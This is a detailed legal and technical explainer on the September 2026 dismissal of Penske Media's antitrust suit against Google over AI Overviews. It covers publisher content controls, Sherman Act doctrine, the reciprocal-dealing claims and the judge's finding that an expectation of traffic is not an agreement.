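# The "no formal bargain" reasoning in the dismissal of Penske Media's antitrust suit over Google's AI Overviews

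## Google Search, publishers and the antitrust law at issue

On 30 September 2026 Amit Mehta, a federal district judge in Washington, DC, dismissed two antitrust suits against Google over AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google shows above the ordinary links in search results. Penske Media Corporation, which publishes *Rolling Stone*, *Variety* and *Billboard*, filed one suit, and Chegg, an education technology company, filed the other. Mehta wrote that the companies had pleaded only an "expectation" that Google would send them visitors in return for free content, and that "an expectation is not an agreement", as Bryant reported in *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed* (2026).

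Both suits date from 2025. According to Rao's summary in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (2026), both allege that a publisher who wanted Google to list its pages also had to accept their use in AI Overviews, and lost traffic and revenue as a result. Whether such a case can succeed without an agreement depends on the claim, because part of US antitrust law applies only to agreements, while part also covers a single firm acting alone. It also depends on the facts, particularly how Google's search listings and its AI answers draw on the same copy of a page.

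### How a web page ends up in an AI Overview

Google answers searches using stored copies of web pages. A program named Googlebot visits pages and copies them, a process called crawling. Google then organizes the copies into a searchable index, which is called indexing. When someone types a query, Google finds matching pages in this index and ranks them. Each ordinary listing has a title, a link and usually a few lines of text from the page, called a snippet.

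Publishers earn nothing from the search listing itself. They make money when a user clicks through and then sees advertisements or subscribes, so they want search referral traffic from Google, the visits that begin with a click on a search result. Kint (2026), in *Forget it. Publishers can't leave Google. That's a problem*, put organic (unpaid) search at roughly 23% of incoming traffic across a representative set of large publishers, down from 25% a year earlier, with more than 90% of that search traffic coming from Google. Kint runs the publishers' trade association Digital Content Next and argues their side, and the figures come from the association's private data. Even after the decline, search remains a very large source of readers.

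Google introduced AI Overviews in 2024. The fullest public account of how they work is the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies in the US government's separate antitrust suit over Google Search, which Mehta also heard. According to the opinion, Google takes the search results for a query and has a large language model, related to its Gemini models, summarize them. Google may first split the query into several related searches and collect pages from all of them, a technique it calls "query fan-out" in its guide for site owners, *AI features and your website*. The summary appears at the top of the page with links to some of the sources. Google produces one only when its systems determine that it would add something.

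Grounding means giving a finished model retrieved pages on which to base its answer. It is separate from training, in which a developer uses content to build the model. Google does both with web pages. It trains its Gemini models partly on a huge body of web text, which it keeps in a repository of pages that Googlebot has visited. One Googlebot visit can therefore supply the ordinary search listing, source material for an AI answer, and a small part of the training data for the model that writes it.

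Mehta was cautious about how AI Overviews affect clicks. He cited "some evidence" that features such as AI Overviews reduce users' interactions with ordinary links. But according to a document he also cited, a page linked inside an AI Overview gets more clicks than it would as an ordinary listing for the same query. Both can be true, because an AI Overview links to only some of the pages competing for a reader's attention, and those pages may gain clicks while the others lose them. Google benefited, with searches in the United States rising by 1.5% to 2% after the launch.

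### What a publisher could switch off

Suppose a magazine wanted Google to keep listing its film reviews exactly as before, with title and snippet, but leave them out of AI Overviews. For most of the time the suits were pending, the magazine could have tried several controls.

The obvious control for a publisher to try was Google-Extended, which a publisher turns on in robots.txt, the file that sets out which automated programs may fetch which pages of a site. Google then stops using the site's content to train its general-purpose models and to ground the Gemini chatbot and Vertex AI, a cloud product for businesses. But Google-Extended has no effect in Google Search, which includes AI Overviews. Press Gazette's *How Google forced publishers to accept AI scraping* noted that a site using the control could still find its articles in the summaries. Google could also still use the content to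 fine-tune the models inside Search, that is, to adjust them after their main training.

The magazine could go further and block Googlebot itself in robots.txt. This keeps the reviews out of AI Overviews because Google no longer has a copy to summarise. But Google also has no copy to index, so the ordinary search listing disappears or shrinks to a bare address found through links on other sites. Google did not offer a separate crawler that publishers could block for AI Overviews alone. Its stated reason was that AI is "integral to how Search functions", so the Googlebot control applied to both Search and AI Overviews. A "noindex" tag also removes the page from both, since Googlebot may fetch it but Google leaves it out of the index.

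That leaves the snippet controls, which work on a page after Google has indexed it. The strongest, "nosnippet", forbids Google to show any text from the page. Google uses a page as a supporting link in AI Overviews only if the page is eligible for a snippet, so a review with this tag is excluded. The review stays in the index, but its search listing shows no text below the title. GSQi's *How to remove content and links from Google AI Overviews*, a guide by a search consultancy, calls the tag "a big hammer" and warns that it will probably bring fewer clicks. Two narrower controls are "max-snippet", which caps the number of characters Google may show, and "data-nosnippet", which withholds marked passages. Both have the same drawback on a smaller scale, because text that the publisher withholds from the AI answer also disappears from the ordinary snippet.

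A magazine could not block its work from Google's AI answers without also harming its ordinary search listing, because both relied on the same crawling, indexing and snippets. Google-Extended, the one control that separated AI uses from search, did not apply to the AI inside Search. Matt Rogerson, who directs public policy at the *Financial Times*, called the result an "unenviable choice" between letting Google keep using publishers' work in this way and becoming invisible to the more than 90% of the British population who use Google Search.

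Google changed this shortly before the ruling. It had said in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* that it was exploring a specific opt-out, and that any new control had to avoid "breaking Search" with a fragmented or confusing experience. In June 2026, while dealing with Britain's competition regulator, it began testing one with some British sites. The setting, announced in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, lets site owners withdraw from AI Overviews and the other AI features in Search. Google said it would not use this choice to rank their sites elsewhere. By 1 September the setting was open to site owners worldwide, according to *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live* (Schwartz, 2026).

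This opt-out setting appears to provide the missing control, but it did not exist when Penske and Chegg sued, and using it may have a drawback. Google has begun to place its Top Stories carousels, the rows of current news articles, inside AI Overviews, and Southern warned in *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot* (2026) that a site that opts out could lose its place there.

### Sections 1 and 2 of the Sherman Act

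The Sherman Act of 1890 is the main US antitrust statute, and its first two sections cover different situations.

Section 1 forbids every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Courts do not read this literally, since almost any contract restrains somebody, and for most arrangements they ask whether the restraint is unreasonable. The plaintiff must first show concerted action, meaning that two or more separate parties acted together. Two newspapers that agree to raise their prices are acting in concert, but if one raises its price and the other independently decides to follow, they are not, even though readers pay the same.

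Section 2 makes it unlawful to monopolise a market, which one firm can do without anyone's agreement. Under the usual test, from *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the plaintiff must show that the firm has monopoly power in a defined market, and that it gained or kept this power by something other than a better product, business skill or luck. Having a monopoly is therefore legal in itself. The violation that matters most here is monopoly maintenance, which means keeping a monopoly by conduct that shuts out rivals.

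The Supreme Court explained in *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984) why the law is stricter with firms that act together. Competition assumes that each firm decides for itself, and an agreement removes one of the independent decision-makers. A single firm that competes aggressively can be hard to tell apart from one that is harming competition, so Congress left single-firm conduct alone unless it threatened monopoly. Plaintiffs suing under Section 1 must therefore prove an agreement but not a monopoly, while those suing under Section 2 need no agreement but must prove monopoly power and harmful exclusion.

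A monopolist that uses contracts to exclude its rivals can violate both sections at once, but Section 2 does not require a contract.

Google's treatment of publishers can be described as a deal in which a publisher hands over its content for search and AI together, and Google in return lists the publisher's pages and sends it readers. It can also be described as a policy that a dominant firm imposed on publishers. Only the first description requires an agreement. Penske brought claims of both kinds, so a finding that there was no agreement could not dispose of all of them in the same way.

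### What a complaint has to contain

Mehta ruled on a motion to dismiss, in which a defendant asks the court to end the case because the complaint states no valid claim. The judge assumes that the complaint's factual statements are true and decides whether they amount to a violation. No witnesses testify at this stage, and the plaintiff has usually not yet had access to the defendant's internal documents.

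*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a Section 1 case about a missing agreement, concerns how much a complaint must contain. Telephone and internet customers sued the large regional phone companies that came out of the break-up of AT&T, claiming that the companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories and hold back new competitors. The customers relied mainly on the companies' behaviour. All the companies had resisted the newcomers, and none had seriously tried to enter a neighbour's region.

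The Supreme Court held that this was not enough. Each company had its own reasons to act that way, so the pattern fitted independent decisions as well as a conspiracy. The Court said a complaint needs enough facts to make the claim "plausible on its face", which under Section 1 means enough to suggest an actual agreement. The majority worried that defendants might settle weak claims to avoid the expense of the enormous document exchanges in antitrust cases. Justice Stevens objected in dissent that the customers had alleged an agreement outright, and that the trial court should at least have made the companies respond before dismissing the case. His objection has force when any evidence of an agreement is in the defendant's files.

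That objection has less force for publishers, because a publisher that made a bargain with Google would know its terms. *Twombly*'s rule that "labels and conclusions" do not count as facts affects them more directly. A publisher can't just call its relationship with Google an agreement. It has to describe what the two sides said or did, and the judge decides whether that amounts to an agreement. The standard also limits Google, which could not win the motion by disputing that AI Overviews had cost the publishers traffic.

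### What Mehta had already decided about Google

Mehta had been hearing the government's case against Google for years when the publishers' suits reached him. The Justice Department and a group of states brought *United States v. Google* in 2020, and in August 2024 he ruled that Google had broken Section 2. He found that Google handled 89.2% of general search queries in the United States and 94.9% of those on mobile devices. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* on the wording of the final judgment, the unlawful monopolies were in general search and in the text advertisements that appear beside general search results.

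Google was liable because of contracts that made it the default search engine on other companies' products, not because of its market shares alone. According to the California Lawyers Association, its partners included the browser developers Apple and Mozilla, the wireless carriers Verizon and AT&T, and the phone makers Samsung and Motorola. These agreements covered about half of all US search queries. In the remedies opinion, *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) restated that the agreements closed a large part of the market to rivals and deprived them of the user queries that a search engine needs to improve. The agreements also weakened the incentive to invest in search and let Google raise the price of text advertisements without fear of competition. He repeated that Google had also earned its position with good engineering and the best search engine in the industry.

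This was a Section 2 case, but the harm came from contracts. There was no question that agreements existed, because Google had signed them and paid billions for them. Publishers were not parties to any of them.

Publishers came into the case at the remedies stage, which ended with the opinion of 2 September 2025. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he barred it from exclusive distribution contracts and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. The government had also asked for two measures on publishers. One would have banned exclusive content deals between Google and publishers, along with clauses that entitle Google to terms at least as good as any rival's. The other would have required Google to let publishers choose which of its products could use their content, so that a site could stay in the search index but refuse to have its pages used to train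 a language model.

In discussing the second measure, Mehta described the publishers' position much as they do. He wrote that they were "caught between a rock and a hard place" because they relied on Google for traffic and so had little choice but to let it crawl their sites. They could keep their content out of AI Overviews only by refusing to be crawled at all, which he called "not a tenable choice" because it might remove them from the index and the results page. This slightly overstates the technical constraint. Mehta compared Google-Extended with a complete block and did not discuss "nosnippet", which would have kept a page in the index with a stripped listing. But a stripped listing also gets fewer clicks, so this option would have reduced the publishers' problem without removing it.

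Mehta nevertheless ordered no opt-out. His first reason was a lack of proof. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had heard evidence about Google's existing controls but "no testimony from a single publisher". Mehta did not doubt that generative AI had created new difficulties for publishers, but wrote that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it". He rejected the proposed ban on exclusive content deals on similar grounds, because the government had not identified any. Several publishers had signed content agreements with both Google and its competitors.

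The judge's second reason was that an antitrust remedy has to fit the violation the court found. Google's violation concerned the companies that distribute its search engine, and he did not consider limiting publishers' ability to opt out to be conduct of the same type or class. This reason would have applied however many publishers had testified. In the opinion's introduction, he added that the proposal was an improper attempt to impose "overly regulatory requirements" on Google.

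Neither of the two main reasons settles whether Google may lawfully treat publishers this way. The lack of testimony was a gap in one trial record. It would not count against a publisher on a motion to dismiss, because the judge has to accept the facts alleged in the complaint. The problem of fit arose because the government had built its case on default contracts and then asked for relief on something else. A publisher that sued could allege that the treatment of publishers was itself the violation, as Penske did later the same month.

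## What Penske alleged and how Google answered

Penske sued on 12 September 2025, ten days after Mehta declined to order an opt-out for publishers. In Penske Media's *Complaint* (2025), the company said that for years it had let Google crawl its sites for search, and Google had sent readers back. Penske called this trade of access for traffic the "fundamental bargain" behind free content on the web. It alleged that Google then began requiring publishers that wanted a place in the index to also supply their pages for AI Overviews, for training the models that write them, and for featured snippets, the extracts Google displays above the ordinary links.

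Penske had good reason to want the traffic. Its publications draw more than 120 million visitors a month in the United States, and Google has indexed 6.7 million of their pages. Much of the content is free to read. Penske relies on advertisements, subscriptions and affiliate commissions, which a shop pays when a reader follows a link from an article and buys something. Penske said that "almost all" of its search referral traffic came from Google.

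The phrase Penske relied on most, "fundamental fair exchange", comes from Google. Penske quoted it repeatedly in its February 2026 brief opposing dismissal, *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Amended Complaint* (2026). The phrase helps Penske because it suggests that Google also saw the relationship as a trade. But a company can talk about a fair exchange with the whole web without promising anything to a particular publisher. Penske's brief relied on the two sides' conduct and Google's public statements, and cited no signed contract or agreed amount of traffic. When Google pointed out that it could not force anyone to click a link, Penske replied that Google owed only "search distribution that in fact induces user clicks". This answers the objection about force but leaves open how many clicks would have been enough.

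Penske Media argued that publishers accepted the new condition because Google's monopoly left them unable to refuse. If several search engines competed for publishers' content, it said, a publisher could turn away any engine that demanded free material for AI and rely on readers from the others. Penske quoted internal Google documents, public since the government's case, that described publishers as facing a "forced choice".

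Penske Media also did not think a separate opt-out would solve the problem. Its original complaint said publishers would hesitate to use one because Google's AI answers push ordinary results down the page. The setting Google introduced in June 2026 would therefore not have fully satisfied Penske.

### The seven claims

Penske's original complaint had six counts. In December 2025 Penske amended it to add a claim that Google had tied its search engine to AI Overviews, according to MLex's *Publishers add tying claim in amended US antitrust complaint against Google* (2025). Penske defended all seven counts in its February brief. PPC Land (2026) reported six counts but named seven.

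| Claim | Legal basis | What Penske alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal dealing | Sherman Act, Section 1 | Publishers agreed, under pressure, to give Google content for AI in return for search referral traffic |
| Reciprocal dealing | Sherman Act, Section 2 | Google used its search monopoly to impose that exchange |
| Tying | Sherman Act, Section 2 | Google offers users its search engine only together with AI Overviews |
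| Monopoly leveraging | Sherman Act, Section 2 | Google used its power in search to gain an advantage in online publishing |
| Monopolisation, by monopoly maintenance | Sherman Act, Section 2 | Free content protects Google's search monopoly by leaving rivals with higher costs |
| Attempted monopolisation | Sherman Act, Section 2 | Google is trying to monopolise online publishing |
| Unjust enrichment | Common law (Penske relied on California cases) | Google profited from content that it obtained by coercion |

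Penske's leading theory was reciprocal dealing, in which a firm that controls something others need uses that power to get something else from them on better terms than it would get in open competition. US enforcers used the theory against large conglomerates in the 1960s, as the antitrust professor John Mark Newman noted in CJR's *The Creative Approach Behind Penske's AI Lawsuit* (2025). Penske alleged that publishers needed search referral traffic and that Google used that need to get their content for AI for free.

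Penske wanted the court to treat this as unlawful in itself, as courts have often treated tying, so that Google could not defend it by pointing to benefits for users. Google answered that courts had too little experience with such claims and that the benefits of AI Overviews were "facially apparent". Penske also argued that it would win even if the court weighed harms against benefits.

Tying resembles reciprocal dealing, except that the pressure falls on a buyer, who has to take a second product to get the first. In Penske's tying claim, the buyers were the people who use Google to search, not the publishers. These users cannot get the search engine without AI Overviews, and publishers lose readers because many users read the AI answer and don't click through to publishers' sites.

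Only the first of the seven claims falls under Section 1. But the Section 2 reciprocal dealing claim also describes an exchange, so Google could attack both claims by denying that there was an exchange. The monopoly maintenance claim was harder to attack this way. Penske argued that Google got for free what some of its rivals had to buy, and that this made Google harder to challenge. That could be true whether or not publishers had agreed to anything.

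### The markets Penske defined

An antitrust plaintiff generally has to identify the market where the defendant has power and the market where competition suffers. Penske had to do this for a relationship with Google in which almost no money changed hands.

Penske began with search referral traffic, which it treated as something publishers buy from Google with their content. It said visitors from other sources were no substitute, because someone who types a query is already looking for something specific, while someone scrolling through social media usually is not, and people can only go directly to a site they already know about. Google objected that it did not sell traffic, since visits result from users' decisions to click. It also said that publishers can make money from visitors who arrive by other routes. Penske replied that a market can exist even if customers pay no money, and that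 Mehta himself had found one for general search, which is free to users.

Publishers are also suppliers, because a search engine needs pages to index. Penske therefore defined a matching input market and alleged that Google had monopsony power in it, meaning power as a buyer to push down what suppliers receive. Google did not pay publishers before AI Overviews and still does not. But publishers used to get more visits in return, so Penske argued that Google had in effect cut the price it paid.

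Penske then defined three markets for AI content: one for training, one for grounding and one for republishing. Penske kept them separate because permission for one use does not include permission for another. A newspaper might let an AI company show extracts from its articles, for example, but not train a model on them. Penske cited OpenAI's partnership with the *Washington Post* and a licensing programme run by Perplexity, an AI search company, as evidence that these markets existed. Google objected that publishers could license the same article for several uses. Penske replied that its theory would work equally well if the court merged all three into one market.

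The last market, online publishing, was much broader. Penske defined it as news articles, periodicals, reports and "other types of information" made available online. According to The Fashion Law's *Google Aims to Shut Down Penske Media Lawsuit Over AI Search* (2025), Google said this covered "nearly all information on the Internet". Penske answered that the market excluded print, and that online publishing needs its own skills, such as building websites and getting them to rank well in search results.

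Google had the stronger argument. Markets normally group products that buyers treat as substitutes, and few people would accept a review in *Variety* in place of advice on infant formula, though Penske publishes both. The definition mattered because the claims of tying, leveraging and attempted monopolisation all depended on this market. Penske also had trouble showing how much of the market Google controlled. It called Google's share "significant" and cited a figure that more than 80% of searches with AI Overviews end without a click. But that figure covers only certain Google searches, so it is weak evidence of Google's share of everything people read online.

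### The evidence of lost traffic and revenue

Penske alleged that its affiliate revenue had fallen by more than a third from its peak, and that its click-through rates (the share of people who click a link after Google shows it to them) had dropped as AI Overviews covered more of the subjects on its sites. The case was dismissed before Google could examine Penske's records. The fall in affiliate revenue could also have had causes other than AI Overviews, since this income depends on how much shops pay and what readers buy as well as on traffic from Google.

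Other figures came from outside studies of search in general. A widely cited study by Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, found that AI Overviews reduced the click-through rate of the top ordinary result by as much as 34.5%. At that rate, a link that would otherwise have drawn 100 clicks would draw about 65. In February 2026 Ahrefs published an update that put the reduction at 58%, and Penske Media cited the update as a reason to let it amend its complaint again if the court found the complaint inadequate.

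CJR reported that the Penske case cited a Pew Research Center finding that users were half as likely to click when an AI summary appeared. Pew analysed the Google searches made in March 2025 by 900 American adults who had agreed to share their browsing records. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of the results pages that had an AI summary and on 15% of those that did not.

Pew's finding is independent of both parties and based on real behaviour, but it does not isolate the effect of the summaries, because Google decides which searches get one. Penske itself says that nearly 90% of the queries that trigger AI Overviews are informational, and someone who wants a quick fact may leave without clicking whether or not there is a summary. This difference in queries may explain part of the gap between 8% and 15%.

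The same problem affects Penske's comparison of figures from Bain, a consulting firm, and Similarweb, a data firm. Bain found that 60% of Google searches end without a click, while Similarweb put the figure at 83% for searches with AI Overviews. Penske also cited forecasts that search traffic would fall by 20% to 60% and that online publishers would together lose up to $2 billion in advertising revenue.

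A senior Google engineer had acknowledged that direct answers "reduce search referral traffic" and hurt publishers' ability to make money. This supports Penske's account of the direction of the effect, but not of its size.

According to Penske, Google did not dispute in its motion that Penske had lost traffic. Google did dispute that the loss resulted from harm to competition. Google spokesman José Castañeda told CJR that people use Search more with AI Overviews, and that this creates "new opportunities for content to be discovered".

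### Google's answers

Chegg had already sued Google with the same lawyers and the same theory of reciprocal dealing, and Google said that Penske's allegations repeated Chegg's "nearly verbatim". The suits differed mainly in the plaintiffs' businesses. Chegg sells study help to students, so an AI Overview that answers a homework question can replace its product. Penske gives much of its content away and loses the income a visit would have brought.

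Google moved to dismiss Penske's original complaint in November 2025 and the amended one on 12 January 2026. According to MLex's *Google seeks dismissal with prejudice of amended publisher antitrust claims* (2026), Google said the plaintiffs and their lawyers were by then on their "fourth complaint" about the same conduct. Google requested dismissal with prejudice, which would bar Penske from bringing the claims again.

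Google's most basic answer was that there was no exchange. It said that it did not buy content from publishers or sell them traffic, and that it had never "promised to deliver" any visitors. Publishers, it argued, let Google index their sites because they wanted people to find them. The Fashion Law's *Google Says AI Overviews Aren't Anticompetitive in Bid to Dismiss PMC Suit* (2026) summarised Google's conclusion that without a transaction there could be no tying, coercion or reciprocity.

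Google added that any pressure publishers felt to allow indexing came from other publishers competing for the same readers. This is probably true of the decision to appear in search at all, but it doesn't explain why a publisher that appears there must also supply free material for AI, which is what Penske objected to.

Google also argued that it had no duty to deal with Penske on Penske's preferred terms. It presented its conduct as a lawful "refusal to deal", according to *Google Moves To Toss Penske Media's AI Overview Suit* (Varona, 2026). Penske replied that Google had not refused to deal with anyone, since it was willing to keep indexing Penske's sites. Penske was challenging the condition Google attached to that indexing.

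As a fallback, Penske invoked an exception that courts have recognised when a dominant firm abandons a voluntary course of dealing. It said Google had done this by changing the terms after years of cooperation. To make that argument, Penske had to describe the change as something Google did "unilaterally", but its Section 1 claim required it to describe the same change as an agreement with publishers. The two descriptions are compatible if Google set the terms alone and publishers then accepted them. But the only visible sign of acceptance was that publishers continued to let Googlebot crawl their sites, as they had before AI Overviews existed.

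Google argued that AI Overviews were a product improvement, a new way to present search results much like featured snippets. In its first motion, as quoted by The Fashion Law, Google wrote, "In PMC's preferred world, Google Search must be frozen in time." If AI Overviews are only a feature of Search, they are not a separate product, and a tying claim requires two products.

Penske answered that it objected only to how Google got the content for AI Overviews, not to AI Overviews themselves. This is a good reply on the reciprocal dealing claim, because Google could have paid for the material and still offered users the same answers. It is less convincing on the tying claim, where Penske did object to how Google had built AI Overviews into Search.

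On payment, Google argued that antitrust law encourages firms to lower their costs. Penske said that this holds only when consumers benefit, and predicted they would not, because publishers with less income would produce less for Google to search and summarise. In its motion, Google called such predictions "sky-is-falling hyperbole".

The two sides also drew opposite conclusions from the licensing deals that other AI companies had signed. Google saw them as evidence of healthy competition, because Penske could sell the same article to several AI companies and Google's use of it did not stop anyone else from buying. Penske saw them as evidence of what its content was worth to companies without a search monopoly, some of which had paid publishers "tens of millions" of dollars. The deals support both points, since Google had not cut its rivals off from publishers' content but did have a cost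 advantage over those that paid. The two sides still disputed whether this advantage harmed competition or only left publishers with less money.

### The hearing in August 2026

Chegg and Penske asked for oral argument in early May 2026, after the court had dismissed claims about AI Overviews from another group of publishers that included the Helena World Chronicle, an Arkansas newspaper company. They said their cases differed from Helena's "in outcome-determinative ways" (MLex, *Chegg, Penske Media seek oral argument on Google's motions to dismiss*, 2026). Mehta quickly denied the request, calling it "unnecessary" and saying he would schedule argument if he needed it (MLex, *Chegg, Penske Media denied US motion for oral argument*, 2026). He heard argument in the Penske case on 25 August.

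The most detailed account of that afternoon comes from Kint, who was in the courtroom but, as head of a publishers' trade association, was not a neutral observer. He reported that Google's lawyers called the original bargain a "vague historical course of dealing" and the predicted damage to publishers "way too speculative", and that they repeatedly described AI Overviews as a product improvement.

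Mehta pushed back. By Kint's account, he said that Google had made its improvements "on the backs of the publishers" and that such improvements "are not immune from antitrust scrutiny". He sympathized with publishers over their lack of control of their content, asked why antitrust law should not apply, and said that it "all seems really unfair". He also observed that a market for AI content was forming, which helped Penske. He suggested that Google's position in some respects resembled an "essential facility", a resource that competitors can't do without and that its owner may, in rare cases, have to share. But he added that this question was above his pay grade.

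*Judge In Penske Vs Google Says AI Situation "Seems Really Unfair"* (Montti, 2026) also reported the remark about unfairness, a day before Kint published his article. That makes the quotation somewhat more reliable, though both reports could come from the same observer.

Judges often test an argument at a hearing without rejecting it, and unfairness alone does not violate the Sherman Act, so Mehta could sympathise with publishers and still conclude that they had no agreement with Google. He reached that conclusion five weeks later, finding only an "expectation", according to Rao's report.

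## Why the judge found no bargain

Mehta rejected reciprocal dealing, the theory that Penske and Chegg shared, by distinguishing an expectation from an agreement. Google had argued in November 2025 that neither company had alleged even the agreement such a claim requires, as Whitford reported in *Penske Media fails to show reciprocal dealing in US AI search case* (2025). The strength of this objection depends on what courts have meant by reciprocal dealing, which they have rarely had to define.

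### Reciprocal dealing in earlier cases

In the main Supreme Court case, *FTC v. Consolidated Foods* (1965), a large food wholesaler and retailer had bought Gentry, one of two firms that made most of the country's dehydrated onion and garlic. Many food processors used these ingredients and sold their own goods to Consolidated, so Consolidated could tell them it would favour suppliers who bought from Gentry. Processors that bought from Gentry to keep Consolidated as a customer were not choosing on price or quality, and rival producers lost sales. The Court held the acquisition unlawful and called this practice, known as reciprocity, "one of the congeries of anticompetitive practices" that antitrust law is meant to stop.

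The case Penske cited only partly supports its argument. The government sued under the Clayton Act, which forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, so it had to show that reciprocal buying was likely but did not have to prove an agreement. The decision supports the view that reciprocity can harm competition, but it does not settle what a plaintiff must show under the Sherman Act.

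Two later appeals court cases come closer. In *Betaseed v. U and I* (9th Cir. 1982), a sugar beet seed company accused a beet processor of using its power as a buyer of farmers' crops to make them buy the processor's seed. In *Brokerage Concepts v. U.S. Healthcare* (3d Cir. 1998), a health insurer pressed a small pharmacy chain that filled its members' prescriptions to hire one of the insurer's affiliates to run the chain's employee health plan. The chain switched to the affiliate from Brokerage Concepts, which sued and won before a jury. The Third Circuit overturned the antitrust verdict because the insurer did not have enough market power.

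In these cases, farmers sold beets and bought seed, and the pharmacy chain sold its services and bought plan administration. The courts didn't have to infer from the circumstances that the two sides were doing business, so they could focus on the stronger side's power and its effect on competition. The cases therefore gave Penske little help in proving that an exchange existed.

In its brief, Penske Media took its test from *Key Enterprises v. Venice Hospital* (11th Cir. 1990), an opinion that the same court later vacated on other grounds. Under that test, one party must have enough market power to "unduly influence" another into treating it better than a free market would, and the other must act "in conformity with the reciprocal arrangement". To have the arrangement condemned without detailed proof of harm, Penske also had to show that it affected a "not insubstantial" amount of commerce.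 That would have been easy, since the Supreme Court once accepted $200,000 as enough and Penske said it spent hundreds of millions of dollars on content. The difficulty was that the test assumes a "reciprocal arrangement" exists.

Penske alleged coercive reciprocity, in which one side accepts the exchange because it cannot risk losing the other's business. Reciprocity can also be mutual, but both kinds involve an agreement. In the mutual kind, a railway and a steelmaker of similar size might agree that the railway will buy the steelmaker's rails and the steelmaker will ship its steel on the railway. Neither forces the other, though competing steelmakers and carriers may still lose business.

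A firm can also buy from a customer without any agreement, hoping for something in return. Google relied on two such cases, *Great Escape v. Union City Body* (7th Cir. 1986) and *United States v. Airco* (S.D.N.Y. 1974). In these cases, the courts found that a firm had decided by itself to buy from another to "maintain good relations" or to "curry favor". Penske Media replied that those courts had a full record of evidence, while Mehta had to read the complaint in Penske's favour. It also said that it had alleged "a bilateral understanding", a phrase from another case Google cited. But a publisher that leaves its site open to Googlebot in the hope of getting visitors looks rather like a firm that buys to curry favour.

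Courts compare coercive reciprocity to tying because in both a firm uses power in one market to force a deal in another. The beet processor allegedly used its power as a buyer rather than as a seller, but the effect was similar, since farmers lost their free choice of seed and other seed companies lost the chance to compete for their business. The comparison does not fit mutual reciprocity, which does not involve this use of power. According to Penske Media, Google conceded that the same standard governs tying and coercive reciprocal dealing.

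Tying and reciprocal dealing still differ in the agreement they require. Singh (2026) explained in *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI* that tying depends on whether a firm makes access to one product conditional on accepting another, while reciprocal dealing requires two parties who agree to buy from each other. A tying claim under Section 1 also needs an agreement, but an ordinary sale usually supplies it. Penske could therefore use tying law to argue about Google's power, but it still had to show an exchange.

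### What the complaints lacked

Mehta held that the complaints did not plausibly allege a bargain. His opinion described Google's position that the publishers had pleaded no agreement in which it promised to "sell" them a specific amount of traffic, "or any traffic whatsoever", in exchange for "buying" their content. *Google AI Overview Lawsuit Dismissed* (Schwartz, 2026) quoted this passage and Mehta's conclusion, in which he agreed with Google that the reciprocal dealing claims were not plausible.

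The quotation marks around "sell" and "buying" point to a weakness in Penske's theory. *Brokerage Concepts* involved two ordinary transactions, and the plaintiff had to show that one depended on the other. Penske alleged a single swap of content for traffic. If Google had not promised any traffic, then neither the traffic nor the content had been sold. Mehta could accept Penske's point that a barter counts as a sale and still ask where Google had committed to provide traffic.

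According to Schwartz, the court found that the publishers had not alleged negotiated terms, commitments or communications showing that both sides agreed. They also had not alleged other facts showing a "meeting of the minds", the traditional phrase for the shared intention behind a contract.

The lack of negotiation is the least serious of these gaps. People make binding agreements every day on terms they can't change, such as when they buy a train ticket. The lack of any commitment on traffic is more serious, because a promise must be specific enough for someone to tell whether it has been kept. If *Variety*'s visits from Google fell from 100 per article to 60, no one could tell from Penske's formula about inducing clicks whether Google had broken its promise. And even a well-defined promise would not bind Google unless Google had agreed to it.

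To fill these gaps, Penske pointed to its history with Google, which had crawled its sites and sent it readers for years while both sides behaved as if the practice would continue. Mehta rejected the idea that a "historical course of dealing" implied an agreement, according to The A.V. Club's *Judge tosses out antitrust lawsuits against Google*. Google's lawyers had used almost the same phrase at the August hearing.

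Conduct can create a contract. For example, someone who lets a gardener work every week, knowing that the gardener expects to be paid, will usually owe the money. But a gardener chooses particular clients, while Googlebot treats *Variety* and a hobbyist's blog the same way by default, copying pages that their owners have not blocked. Google also tells site owners that it does not guarantee to crawl, index or show any page. Years of repetition show that Google and Penske both found the practice useful, but are weaker evidence that either had committed to continuing it.

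Penske's better evidence was companies' public statements. Its complaint cited Google's claim that publishers who contribute good content are rewarded with search traffic. Its brief added a February 2026 blog post in which Microsoft described an "implicit value exchange" behind the open web. These statements support Penske's account of why publishers take part in search. They are weaker evidence of a commitment, since Microsoft was describing the web as a whole, and few people would infer that it had a contract with every site in Bing.

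Penske Media also objected that it had alleged a longstanding agreement and that Mehta had to accept this on a motion to dismiss. But under *Twombly*'s rule about labels, Mehta had to assume that Google crawled the sites, sent the traffic and made the statements, but not that these facts added up to an agreement.

The lack of an agreement seems to have defeated the reciprocal dealing claim under Section 2 as well as Section 1. Singh reported that the reciprocal dealing claims failed because there was no agreement, and drew no distinction between the two sections. Although Section 2 does not require concerted action, a plaintiff that alleges reciprocal dealing as the unlawful conduct has to show the dealing under either section.

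### "How a general search engine works"

Mehta wrote that an expectation is not an agreement and added, "It is simply how a general search engine works," as Bryant reported. A publisher that knows how Google crawls and lists pages can expect visitors even though nobody has promised it any.

Suppose a restaurant gives a guidebook writer a free meal in the hope of a good review. The guidebook recommends the restaurant, and diners come. The restaurant gave something of value and got what it hoped for, and this may happen every year. But the guidebook's publisher never agreed to provide diners in exchange for the meal, so it can drop the restaurant from the next edition without breaking any agreement.

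This reasoning resembles *Twombly*, where the phone companies' behaviour made sense without a conspiracy. Google would crawl and link to pages with or without a bargain, because a search engine that did neither would be useless. The traffic Penske received is therefore what one would expect whether or not Google had promised it.

The explanation fits ordinary search much better than it fits AI Overviews. Search engines have always copied pages to list them, but Google only recently chose to write answers from the same copies, and the opt-out it introduced in 2026 suggests that Search can function without using every site in this way. But Mehta's remark was about the traffic publishers expected, which was Google's side of the supposed bargain. If Google never promised traffic, it did not break a promise by introducing AI Overviews, however much traffic they took away.

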